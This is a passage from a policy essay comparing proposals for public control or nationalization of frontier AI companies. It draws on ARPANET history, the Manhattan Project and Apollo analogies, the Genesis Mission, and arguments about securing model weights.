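| Proposal | Funding | Operation | Rules of use | Final authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's public rules | Investors and customers | Companies | Companies, within public limits | Companies, within public limits |
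| Bernie Sanders's stock tax | Investors and customers | Companies | Companies | Shared with a public fund |
| Schneier and Sanders | Taxpayers and users | Public laboratories and utilities | Public agencies | Congress and public agencies |
| Belfield's allied project | Governments and companies | Contractors | The partnership | Mainly the US government |

None of the four needs the Defense Department to be in charge. That matters because the department's final authority over the ARPANET let it restrict who could join a network that civilians had mostly built.

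### The case against one

The Manhattan Project was secret and led by the military, with one product, one customer and one intended use. Lawfare contrasts it with the Apollo program, though each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, equal to roughly $100 billion today. AI has many uses, and *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay in Hyperdimensional, asks whether a Manhattan Project for electricity or computers would have made sense.

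A takeover would also be expensive. Buying OpenAI alone at its March valuation would cost more than eight years of spending at the level of either program. Seizing the companies without payment would avoid that expense, but Belfield expects strong legal and political opposition, and the employees could leave. He therefore thinks full nationalization is very unlikely and prefers a partnership in which companies keep some of the profit.

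In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects on principle to both outright government ownership and "soft" versions such as equity stakes, because officials would choose which companies and technologies deserve support. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power and could lead to Chinese-style social controls. In *Who should own AI?* (2026), Khanna argues for keeping the state as a referee.

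Thierer appeals to the history of communications, which only partly supports him. The AT&T monopoly did hold back competition for decades, and DCA's restrictions kept people off the ARPANET. But the early internet was built with public money rather than private investment, and a government-funded backbone connected the universities before commercial carriers could. Public funding worked well for starting networks. Problems usually arose when the government gave one company a privileged position, as it did with ANS and Network Solutions. Government equity stakes in a few chosen AI companies might repeat that mistake, because the government would gain financially when their competitors failed.

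The government's largest AI effort so far, the Genesis Mission, avoids this problem because its aim is to speed up science. The Energy Department program, which began in November 2025, links the national laboratories' computers and data. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it for 278 projects (Stan (2026), *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Its chief, Darío Gil, calls his goal an "Internet of Science" (Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The order that created it invokes the Manhattan Project, but an essay in the Alexander Hamilton Society's journal points out that it has no means of bringing in the private companies that build the largest models. That is a weakness if the aim is to win a race to AGI. But as a way for government to support AI without controlling the companies, the program is closer to what ARPA and NSF did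 well.

The security argument is the hardest for opponents to answer, because companies may not be able to stop a determined foreign intelligence service. But protecting a company's weights does not require owning the company or deciding what its civilian customers may do. Belfield expects the necessary measures, including background checks, travel restrictions and windowless rooms, to slow research and make hiring harder. Companies are unlikely to accept them unless their competitors must do the same, so the government would have to impose them on all companies. That would involve the state deeply in the companies' daily work without changing the rules for civilian use.
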